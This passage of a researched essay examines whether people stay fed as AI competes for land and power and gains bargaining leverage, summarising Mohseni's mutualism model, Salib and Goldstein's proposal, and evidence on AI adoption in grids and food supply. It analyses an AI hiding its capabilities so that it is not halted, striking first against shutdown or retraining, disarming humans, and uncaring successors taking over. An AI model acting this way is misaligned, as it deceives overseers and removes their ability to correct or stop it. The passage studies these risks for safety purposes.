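| $40 | $2,000 | $650 a tonne |
| $50 | $12,000 | $3,150 a tonne |

At $38, the land is still used to grow wheat. A data centre that paid $50 could drive the price of wheat to almost 16 times its present level. A person living on wheat alone would need about 230 kilograms a year, which costs $46 at $200 a tonne, $150 at $650 and $725 at $3,150. Most people in rich countries could pay even the highest price, although meat would cost far more because animals eat so much grain. For someone who lives on $2 a day, wheat at $3,150 a tonne would take almost all of their income.

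The rents in the table are the most that a solar firm could pay. As long as it can build on desert, poor pasture or another farmer's field, it has to offer only slightly more than the land already earns. Rents reach the maximum only when suitable sites run short, which depends on how much land the machines need.

AI systems need very little land at present. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports a forecast by PJM, which runs the largest electricity market in the United States, that demand from data centres there could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. Supplying that much power day and night would take about 613 million megawatt-hours a year. Solar panels that generate 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare each year would need about 600,000 hectares to supply it, an area equal to 0.04% of the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. Panels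 to generate all the electricity the world uses today would cover an area equal to about 2% of that cropland.

Electricity generation would have to reach about 25 times the world's present supply before solar panels took up half of all cropland, even if every panel were on a field and none on deserts, roofs or water. No forecast for the next decade comes close to that. But ten doublings of the land needed for PJM's new data centres would take up about 40% of the world's cropland, and if demand doubled every three years, this would happen in 30 years. Demand could keep doubling for that long only if there were still profitable ways for AI to use the power. Growiec and colleagues also mention that the AI economy might operate entirely in space, where it would not use the Earth's farmland.

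### Power prices and wages so far

The clearest evidence of competition between AI and households is the price of electricity. PJM, a US grid operator serving 66 million people, holds auctions to pay power stations in advance to be available when demand is high, and customers bear the cost. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. That share is somewhat less than $500 per resident, although businesses pay part of it.

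Data centres account for a smaller share of the whole bill. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that wholesale power costs in PJM rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 it covers, and that data centres accounted for 9% of that total.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue instead, in *Full of Cold Air*, that bills rose by about 20% mainly because of how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They spent six months reconstructing PJM's main model and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own energy model, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly designed auction can make new demand raise bills more than it needs to.

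Neither explanation involves a physical limit on energy. Power is scarce in PJM because new supply arrives slowly, but people can build more power stations. Barnett thinks this kind of shortage could hurt people in the short run, and so far it has raised their bills. A price cap does little by itself to fix the shortage. Prices in the July 2026 auction reached PJM's cap, and Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the shortage of reserve power still got worse. A cap on bread prices would have the same weakness if there were no land left for growing wheat.

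Wages have not collapsed. Growiec and colleagues call AI's economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, although they cite research which found that AI lowers labour's share of income across European regions. Steady wages are weak evidence against the pessimists, because an economy could look healthy for years before wages collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first by making the economy more productive, and lowers them only when machines have taken over most tasks.

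### Keeping land and power for people

Farming makes up only about 1% of the American economy, so a much richer society could easily spend many times as much on food. Korinek and Suh's formula supports this reply as long as land earns a small share of income. If land earns 10%, setting aside a third of it for people would reduce total output by about 4%, however large the economy became. If land became the main limit on production and its share rose to 90%, as it might after machines had filled most of the available space, the same reserve would reduce output by about 31%. Protecting farmland would therefore reduce output least early on, when few people would see a need for it.

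Governments already have the tools to do this. Zoning laws can keep fields in crops however much a solar firm offers, and regulators can charge data centres separate electricity tariffs so that households do not pay for their power stations. The US grid operator PJM is moving in this direction. Its board has proposed plans for curtailing data centres (Howland 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). PJM says that its plan to buy more power will succeed only if states protect households from the costs. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centres from the demand forecast, warning that going ahead in December could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

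AI could also make food cheaper to grow, especially by reducing the land needed. In the wheat example, robots that did all the farm's work and supplied its seed, fuel and machinery for free would save $600 a hectare. The farmer could then match the solar firm's $2,000 by selling wheat at $500 a tonne instead of $650. Doubling the yield at the same cost would lower the price to $325. Cheap labour helps little once rent is the main cost, whereas better crops or food grown in factories would reduce the land each person needs. Restrepo's expectation that AI will expand the supply of land and energy depends on such land-saving advances.

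Each of these replies is stronger for the next few decades than for the distant future that worries Barnett. The legal protections also need a government that will maintain them against the firms that want the land. Kulveit and colleagues expect those firms to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needs.

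## The view that people are provided for only while they are needed or can impose costs

People who can neither earn enough to buy food nor live on what they own would depend on whoever controls food production, which might be a government, a company or an independent AI. On the bleakest of the three views, they will eat only while they have leverage, which means they can withhold something the controller needs, or harm it, if the two sides fail to agree.

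### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have treated people fairly well largely because states needed them. Rulers relied on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government. This limits how badly a ruler can treat the population they come from.

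AI could weaken each of these protections. If machines do most of the work, their owners will pay most of the tax. Surveillance systems could detect a protest before it grows, and autonomous weapons would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may one day write and interpret laws too complex for people to follow. A legal right to a food payment could then become harder to enforce.

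*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument to companies. It says powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A state that pays for schools collects more tax later, and a software company that gives its engineers free meals keeps them from joining a rival. The paper argues that once AI does the work better and more cheaply, money spent on people earns nothing back.

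Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs are safe because, for example, parents will always want human teachers. They answer that someone still has to pay for the school. They also suggest that a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes would be a sign that the change has begun. That share averaged 11.5% in 2022 across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They would expect it to climb towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia does.

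Votes could still protect people after their work has lost its value. Rich countries already support millions of pensioners who no longer work but still vote. David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's, doubts that this would last. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and imagined a country where 30% or 40% of people had no work and could spend their days demanding larger payments from the state. He expects a government in that position to restrict protest, which it could do because it would no longer need people to move about freely in order to work.

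Drago and Laine likewise expect revolts to fail against states with cheap autonomous drones. Trammell and Patel are less sure that people without work would be powerless. That depends on whether future weapons are more useful to crowds or to states, which economic models can't predict.

Taxing capital to pay everyone an income, as the optimists propose, may make people more dependent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government needs its citizens' cooperation when it relies on their taxes, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. Duvenaud adds that people sharing a fixed sum would have reason to argue that others deserve less. Universal basic capital would reduce this dependence on the state because citizens would hold their own stakes, but the state would still have to enforce their ownership.

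Ownership may protect people less than it seems to. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example gives only mild cause for concern about food, because the aristocrats lost influence but still had enough to eat. Duvenaud concedes that people may be very cheap to keep alive and that their property rights may survive, and he calls this one of the less certain parts of his argument.

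### A bargain with an independent AI

An independent AI would not have to please voters or rely on taxpayers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, models what people could still get from it by agreement. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be apart. Many people hope that humans and AI will have such a relationship because each will need the other.

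A peaceful agreement can still leave the weaker side badly off. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between people and AI would destroy 20% of the world's resources, and the winner would take the rest. If each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. But if people had only a 5% chance of winning, they could expect 4% from fighting and would do better to accept 5%, even if they had owned everything before the AI arrived.

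That 4% is people's disagreement point, which is what a party will have if bargaining fails. Earlier work on conflict with AI mostly compared peace with war. Mohseni compares the peaceful agreement with life before AI, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Share of all resources that people get; the AI gets the rest |
| *s* | Productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
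| *κ* | The AI's capability: its output from one unit of resources |
| *θ* | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people's help, from 0 to 1 |
| *x̄* | Smallest share that keeps human workers and institutions going |
| *α* | The AI's alignment: the weight it gives to human wellbeing, from 0 to 1 |
| *δ* | Fraction of their earlier wellbeing that people lose if bargaining fails |
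| *γ* | Fraction of its possible output that the AI loses if bargaining fails |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power from other advantages, such as patience and speed, from 0 to 1 |

Human wellbeing in the model is

*u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)*

This curve rises steeply when people have little and flattens as they get more. Before AI, people had all the resources, so *x* and *s* were both 1 and their wellbeing was 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them (*s* = 5), people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. In general, the share they need, *x_h*, is 1/*s*.

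The AI produces *κ(1 − x)* as long as people get at least *x̄*. If they get less, they stop supporting it, and it produces only *θκ(1 − x)*. What the AI tries to maximise combines its own output with human wellbeing:

*AI's payoff = (1 − α) × output + α × u(x)*

An AI with *α* = 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. With a higher *α*, it also gives them resources because it cares about them. "Care" here describes how the AI behaves, and Mohseni makes no claim about whether it feels anything.

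The baseline in this model is the average quality of life before AI, when most people lived well above subsistence. The average could fall below that baseline while people still had enough to eat, or stay above it while some people starved.

### What an uncaring AI would agree to

Suppose an AI has a capability of 10 and does not care about people at all. Suppose also that *s* is 5 and that people need at least a tenth of the resources to keep working (*x̄* = 0.1). If the AI gives people the 20% that would make them as well off as before, it keeps 80% and produces 8. Whether it accepts this split depends on what it could produce alone.

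| Independence (*θ*) | Output without people | Largest share it could give people without losing by it | Goods this share would give people, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.8 | 8 | 20% | The same |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% | Half as much |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | None |

Both sides can gain only while *θ* is below 0.8. The general condition is

*θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)*

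Making an AI ten times as capable would not change the share of its output that depends on people's help, because it would produce ten times as much both with that help and without it. An uncaring AI that can produce everything alone gives people nothing in exchange for their help, and they keep only what it can't or doesn't take.

This limits Smith's argument from comparative advantage, which in the model shows only that *θ* is below 1. If people as a whole add only 5% to what the AI could otherwise achieve, it will not give them 20% of the resources. Competition between AIs would help people get the full value of their work, but it would not raise that value. Mohseni also notes that copies of one model might bargain as a single party instead of competing.

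People may also get much less than their work is worth. The next table applies the model to an AI with *θ* = 0.5, when people would lose half their earlier wellbeing if the two sides failed to agree (*δ* = 0.5). The AI could give up half the resources without being worse off. How much it does give up depends on its bargaining power.

| AI's bargaining power (*p*) | Share that people get | Goods compared with before AI |
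|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.2 times as much |
| Close to 1 | 10% | Half as much |

In the last row, people get just enough to keep them working. The AI still depends on them for half its productivity, yet they have only half of what they had before it existed. As its bargaining power approaches 1, human wellbeing approaches

*max((1 − δ) × 0.63, u(x̄))*

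which is the larger of what people would have if bargaining failed and what keeps them working. Being needed therefore guarantees people very little. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of settings and found that an agreement good for both sides was possible without any care in 62% of them. The two sides reached such an agreement in only 37%, because in the rest the AI bargained people down below their earlier standard. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the settings, so they are not forecasts.

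People who can impose costs on the AI have a second kind of leverage. An uncaring AI can then agree to leave them as well off as before only if

*x_h < 1 − θ + γ*

so what it needs from people and what it fears from them add together. Suppose that the AI needs nothing from people (*θ* = 1) but they could destroy 5 units of its output. For an AI with a capability of 10, that is half of everything it could produce, and it would give up the 20% they need to avoid the loss. For an AI with a capability of 100, the same damage is only 5%, and it would rather take the loss. Threats keep working only if people's ability to do damage grows about as fast as the AI's output. An AI that paid people only because it feared them would also be better off without them, so it would presumably look for ways to disarm them.

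### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI neither needs people nor fears them, only care can keep them as well off as they were. When *θ* is 1 and the AI has almost all the bargaining power, the alignment required is

*α\* = κ / (κ + s/e)*

where *e* is about 2.718. The term *s/e* is how fast human wellbeing rises with extra resources when people have exactly the share they need. For any split of bargaining power, the requirement is at least *κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)*.

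| Capability (*κ*) | Productivity in human hands (*s*) | Minimum *α* however the two sides bargain | *α* required if the AI has almost all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In the first row, an extra unit of resources would add 10 to the AI's output but raise human wellbeing at a rate of only 1.84. The AI gives up that unit only if it weighs human wellbeing at least 5.4 times as heavily as its own output. In the second row, the required weight is 54 times. In the last row, resources in human hands become more productive at the same pace as the AI, so people need a smaller share and the required weight does not rise.

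The value of *α* depends on the units. If we measured wellbeing from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the same AI making the same choices would need an *α* of only 0.05 in the first row and 0.35 in the second. So nobody can test whether a real system's alignment is above 0.84. But in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1, which is perfect alignment, if resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people.

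Training may also produce an AI that cares about something slightly different from human wellbeing. For instance, an AI meant to keep people well fed might maximise the number of meals it records. Suppose *α* is 0.9, but only half of what the AI tries to improve for people is their actual wellbeing, and the other half is a score that giving people more resources would not change. In the model, the AI then bargains as if *α* were 0.82, just below the 0.84 required in the first row.

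### Promises, concealment and rival suppliers

People still have most of the leverage today, so they could refuse to build an AI that would later treat them badly. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. In the first, people and AI have an agreement, and people can halt further development to keep it. If they continue, they have to bargain again in the second with a more capable and more independent AI. Continuing may create enough new wealth to make both sides better off, but people will halt anyway if they expect too small a share. A promise from the AI would solve the problem if people could rely on it, but it would have to bind the AI later, when the AI might be able to outwit whoever enforced it.

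A little care can make this problem worse. In a worked example, Mohseni raises the AI's capability from 2 to 100 and checks a grid of possible levels for its later independence and bargaining power.

| Alignment (*α*) | Share of cases in which people halt although both sides could have gained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

An AI with an *α* of 0.8 treats people very well in the first period, when it is still weak, but does not care enough to treat them equally well later. People therefore have more to lose by continuing.

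People also need to know when to stop an AI, and the AI may have reason to mislead them. If people would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, every highly capable AI does better by hiding its abilities, unless tests are likely to catch it or the drawbacks of hiding them are too great. In the model, this holds whether or not the AI cares about people, so finding that an AI had hidden its abilities would not show that it was hostile.

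Even if people built an AI that cared enough about people, its successors might not. Suppose AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A system that leaves people 20% of its resources then grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless somebody finds and penalises the uncaring system. The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the share left to people. If inspectors catch half of the uncaring systems and take half their resources, the expected loss is 25%, which is enough. If they catch only 30%, the expected loss falls to 15% and the uncaring systems take over. Mohseni includes customers who leave and developers who withdraw a model among the possible penalties.

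The model has so far treated people as one group. But an AI needs some people much more than others, and it pays well only for what it can't get elsewhere. If several identical groups of engineers could each maintain its power lines, they would undercut one another until none got more than its disagreement point, however badly the AI needed the power lines. People have leverage only if they control a chokepoint, an input that the AI can get only from a single supplier or united group. A union of all the engineers would control one, and the factories that make advanced chips might too.

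In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of people control such a chokepoint. Even if the AI does not care about them, they stay better off than before AI until *θ* passes 0.92. For the other 95% to stay better off, the AI needs an *α* of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the minority on both, it would need no care from the AI at *θ* = 0.5. Under the original assumptions, the majority might have to rely on the goodwill of those who own the chip factories. Drago and Laine fear the same position for people whose work the state no longer needs.

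### Whether trade and law could hold the bargain together

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about agreements with AI, though they begin from a grim position. The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will help. An AI that expects this has reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs:

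| | People's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0 | 5,000 |
| Only people attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down may not help either, since people gain nothing by honouring it and the AI has no reason to trust them.

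Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems sign contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. People might sell an AI computing power in return for a vaccine. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and in their example each side gains 3 units of value from it. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people, though the groups in their examples all still needed human workers. There is less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, and Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

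In the calculation, a distant trade is also worth as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued later trades less, they would need more of them. That holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, so attacking is still the better choice. A 0.1% chance after each trade that the AI will never need people again has the same effect. The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little, but an AI that expects to stop needing people soon has less reason to avoid attacking.

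To show why an AI might go on needing people, Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can maintain its computers better than people can, but repairs would use computing time it could spend finding primes, so it hires people to do them. This is comparative advantage again, and it fails in the same case Smith describes, when energy is the scarce input. Salib and Goldstein think a highly capable AI might escape such a shortage by building fusion reactors.

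Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work loses all value to AI, and they exclude from it any system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. Such a system would have to win quickly and lose almost nothing, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. To keep AI from reaching that point, they would deny it any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private.

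This brings them close to Mohseni, who agrees that repeated trade keeps the peace while it is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement. They disagree mainly about how long that will last. In Mohseni's model, the gains from trade shrink to nothing as *θ* approaches 1, and a law helps only while the AI would lose enough by breaking it. Someone also has to enforce the law. If people no longer can, enforcement has to come from another AI, which must itself care about people, or from a constraint built into the first AI, which is a kind of alignment. The same reply applies to Hanson's law-abiding robots.

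### Limited goals, cheap people and being left alone

An AI might have goals that it can satisfy completely. Once it had calculated enough primes or built enough machines, more land would be worth little to it, and a small amount of care for people would be enough to make it leave that land to them. Mohseni accepts this, and the results change considerably if it is true. Among settings that gave people a weak position in every respect, the median alignment required was 0.98 when resources became more valuable to the AI as its capability grew, and 0.51 when they did not. In the latter case, no combination of settings required near-perfect alignment.

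The claim that people will need a nearly perfect AI therefore depends on the AI's goals being insatiable. Mohseni supports this assumption with the common argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. The argument gives a reason to expect an AI with such a goal to seek more resources, but it does not show that developers will build AI with open-ended goals, or that the value of resources to an AI will keep rising faster than their value to people.

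Economic growth might also make the share of resources that people need so small that supplying them would hardly matter. With *s* at 5,000, people would need only 0.02% of all resources to be as well off as before. Mohseni replies that an AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to give them even that. Growth does help if the AI cares about people to some degree, as the case where *s* rises in step with *κ* shows. Food limits this effect, because technology can reduce the land and energy needed to feed a person only up to a point.

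Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would lose nothing when bargaining failed (*δ* = 0) and could go on farming their own land and living as before. Mohseni accepts this, and argues that an independent, uncaring AI would end mutualism because it would gain nothing from people, but would make them worse off than before only if it also wanted resources they were using. It could get those resources without a war by outbidding people for land and power, as the solar firm outbids the wheat farmer.

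Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and we still can't live without them. According to Mohseni, such partnerships last when the stronger partner goes on needing the weaker one or comes to control its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what they did. Farm animals survive under human control, because people feed them and decide how many there will be. People who lived as farm animals do might be well fed, but they would have no say over whether that continued.

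Several of the model's main assumptions are unproved. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain better, be less vulnerable to them and be able to harm them more. But new kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case *θ* would stay below 1 however capable AI became. The model also assumes that how people and AI divide resources depends on what each would have if they stopped cooperating. It would fit badly if human owners kept AI as a tool, because the bargain would then be between those owners and everyone else.

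The assumption about need is the easiest of these to check. An AI that can do every office job still depends on people if they build its chips, run its power stations and repair its cables. Mohseni thinks this dependence would end only when AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Until then, people could in principle refuse to keep the machines running, provided they acted together and could feed themselves in the meantime.

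## How far food and energy depend on AI, and whether people could manage without it

All three views assume that AI comes to control the production of essentials, but in 2026 it controls little of that production. On most farms and power grids, AI forecasts, inspects and recommends, while people and older kinds of software make the operating decisions. AI acts alone mainly in narrow jobs, such as picking out weeds to spray or working out how much milk a shop should order.

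| Part of the system | AI's usual role | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Advises | Run the control room, with help from older automatic controls |
| Tractors and sprayers | Acts under supervision, but picks out weeds alone | Set the job, watch for trouble, make repairs |
| Greenhouses | Acts under supervision | Choose the growing plan, tend and pick the crop |
| Food processing | Sorts and rejects items alone, otherwise advises | Run the line and answer for food safety |
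| Warehouses and shop orders | Acts alone on routine orders and robot routes | Handle exceptions, drive lorries, fill shelves |

### Power grids

ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas and serves more than 27 million people. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools it already uses. They predict, from two hours to a week ahead, how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, some of which could go unnoticed for more than six months. It listed language models that would advise operators in an emergency only as a possibility.

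ERCOT says AI adoption is slow, partly because power engineers hesitate to trust recommendations that nobody can explain. Its data are patchy, few of its staff have trained in machine learning, and security rules limit its use of cloud computing.

Texas's power grid still depends on software. Every five minutes, a conventional program calculates how much each power station should generate, which no human team could do in time. Unlike an AI system, the program follows rules that engineers wrote and can check.

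The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, is testing AI assistants for control rooms and planning offices. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents one that explains grid alarms in plain English and suggests basic actions to the operator. Another uses a group of AI agents to run grid simulations, but an engineer has to approve the scope beforehand and reviews the results. The US Energy Department is paying for similar tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

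China has given AI a larger role. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes a platform that handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading at a 10-gigawatt complex of dams, wind farms and solar farms in Sichuan. Staff used to spend one to two hours forecasting river flow and making a plan based on the forecast, which now takes about ten minutes. The company still staffs a control centre, so this is closer to supervised operation than to AI running the complex alone.

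AI may be given more freedom to control small devices. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many batteries, cars and other equipment to help balance the grid. In summer 2026, electric car owners at a charging station in Chengdu earned money by feeding power back to the grid at peak hours. Once such cars are connected to a virtual power plant, AI is due to schedule when they charge and discharge, within limits on range and battery level that the owners set. Xinhua reports that China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts in June 2026. That is a little over 1% of the country's peak demand, which passed 1,500 gigawatts in 2025.

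American utilities mostly use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that uneven results and poor records hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

The 15 Nordic grid operators surveyed in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) regarded automation as essential because wind and solar power make the grid harder to balance, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had worked with outdated systems and too many tools. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, though the same worries appear in ERCOT's account.

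### Farms, food factories and shops

Automatic steering is the most common form of automation in crop fields. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used it in 2023. Most of these systems use satellite positioning to follow a planned line, which requires little AI, and a driver sits in the cab.

The machinery maker John Deere also sells equipment that lets a tractor till a field with nobody on board. The farmer starts the tractor from a phone and can watch it from elsewhere, while cameras detect obstacles. Deere's See & Spray system identifies weeds as the sprayer passes and opens only the nozzles above them, too quickly for anyone to approve each choice. Deere reported that farmers used it on about 5 million acres in 2025, equal to a little over 1% of American cropland. Regulators have slowed the adoption of driverless machines in some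 places. In 2022 California's workplace-safety board refused a tractor maker's request to relax a rule that requires an operator at the controls of most moving farm vehicles.

Greenhouses suit AI better than open fields because a computer can already control the heat, light and water. In 2018 Wageningen University in the Netherlands invited five teams to grow cucumbers remotely with AI, and compared their results with those of experienced growers. One team made a larger profit than the growers. People still had to prune the plants and pick the cucumbers. Commercial systems now adjust the climate day and night, following a plan the grower chooses.

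In food factories, AI-based optical sorters use jets of air to remove stones, mouldy nuts or green potatoes, without a person approving each rejection. Conventional controllers run most of the cooking, chilling and packing. US food-safety rules require a qualified person to prepare a factory's safety plan or oversee its preparation, and government inspectors examine carcasses at slaughterhouses.

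AI probably acts alone most often in ordering stock for shops. Blue Yonder, a software supplier, reported almost a decade ago that its system was placing 13 million orders a day for the British supermarket chain Morrisons, and that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred. Robots also do much of the lifting in newer warehouses. Walmart agreed in 2022 to install them in all 42 of its regional distribution centres in the United States. Software decides where each case goes and which robot fetches it. People still drive the lorries and fill the shelves.

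None of these systems is independent AI, because people set their goals, own the machines and can replace the software. But a shop can still run out of food if its ordering system stops working and its staff no longer know how to order without it.

### Whether dependence would become too costly to reverse

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the strongest warning about such dependence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Mowshowitz, they expect competition to push firms into handing more decisions to AI. Business would then move too fast for human managers to follow, and firms would need more AI just to keep up. People would also lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually nobody could switch the systems off without losing their livelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the power grid, which no country could shut down without immense harm.

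People have depended on electricity for a century and have benefited from it because they can repair the grid, regulate it and change who runs it. Similarly, depending permanently on AI of some kind would be less dangerous than depending on one particular system that nobody could correct or replace.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to shut down an AI system, but be unable to use them because it has no other way to provide the service the system provides. They say this is "not inevitable", since independent fallbacks, people who keep their expertise and rehearsed handovers all make a shutdown less disruptive.

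Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly organisations adopt it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill, because firms there have to satisfy regulators and earn trust gradually. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its California permit for driverless cars after an accident, while its more cautious rival Waymo expanded.

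The evidence from control rooms in 2026, particularly ERCOT's account, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Food ordering and warehousing are closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because margins are thin, a wrong order costs little and no regulator has to approve the software. Food may therefore come to depend on AI sooner than electricity.

Adoption may not stay slow. ERCOT hopes that methods for explaining a model's output will overcome its engineers' distrust, which would remove one of the main obstacles to adoption in control rooms. The operator of the Sichuan complex, working under different rules and incentives, has already adopted AI faster.

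Skills can also fade while people are still nominally in charge. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If AI did cause the fall, it did so within months.

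### What two cyberattacks cost

Two attacks in 2025 show how much food supply already depends on ordinary software. AI control caused neither of them.

United Natural Foods is a wholesaler that supplies about 30,000 shops and other customers in North America, including Whole Foods. On 5 June it discovered an intrusion into its computer systems and took some of them offline. Staff kept some deliveries going with manual workarounds, but many shops had gaps on their shelves. The company had restored its main ordering and invoicing systems by 26 June, three weeks later. It estimated its losses at $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in profit.

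UNFI sells about $32 billion of goods a year, so the lost sales equal roughly a fifth of its normal sales for three weeks. The workarounds and the systems that came back early seem to have kept most of the food moving.

In Britain, the Co-op disclosed a cyberattack on 30 April 2025 after shutting down parts of its computer systems. Its roughly 2,300 food shops stayed open, but deliveries fell and many shelves emptied. The company began restoring its systems after about two weeks. It later put its lost revenue at £206 million, about a week's revenue for the whole group, and expected the attack to reduce its profit for the year by £120 million.

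Few customers went hungry, mainly because they could shop elsewhere. People on some Scottish islands had little choice, since the Co-op was their main food shop. People at the company decided to depart from normal ordering and send its 12 most remote shops three times their usual allocation of available goods. If every supermarket used the same system and it failed, customers would have no rival shop to go to. Sienicki and Sienicki call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared weakness stops several services at once. It differs from a cascade, in which the failure of one service, such as electricity, brings down another.

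### Working by hand and growing food at home

A fallback is a way to obtain or produce essentials without the AI-run system. For electricity, it may be as simple as a manual switch. In December 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, restored the supply by hand within about six hours, and operated parts of the grid manually for months afterward. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them, both of which a newer grid may lack.

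Food is harder to replace quickly, because crops take months to grow. People often cite Russia in the 1990s as proof that households can feed themselves. As the economy collapsed, household plots' share of farm output rose from about a quarter in 1990 to more than half by the end of the decade, according to the state statistics service. Households grew around 90% of the country's potatoes and most of its vegetables.

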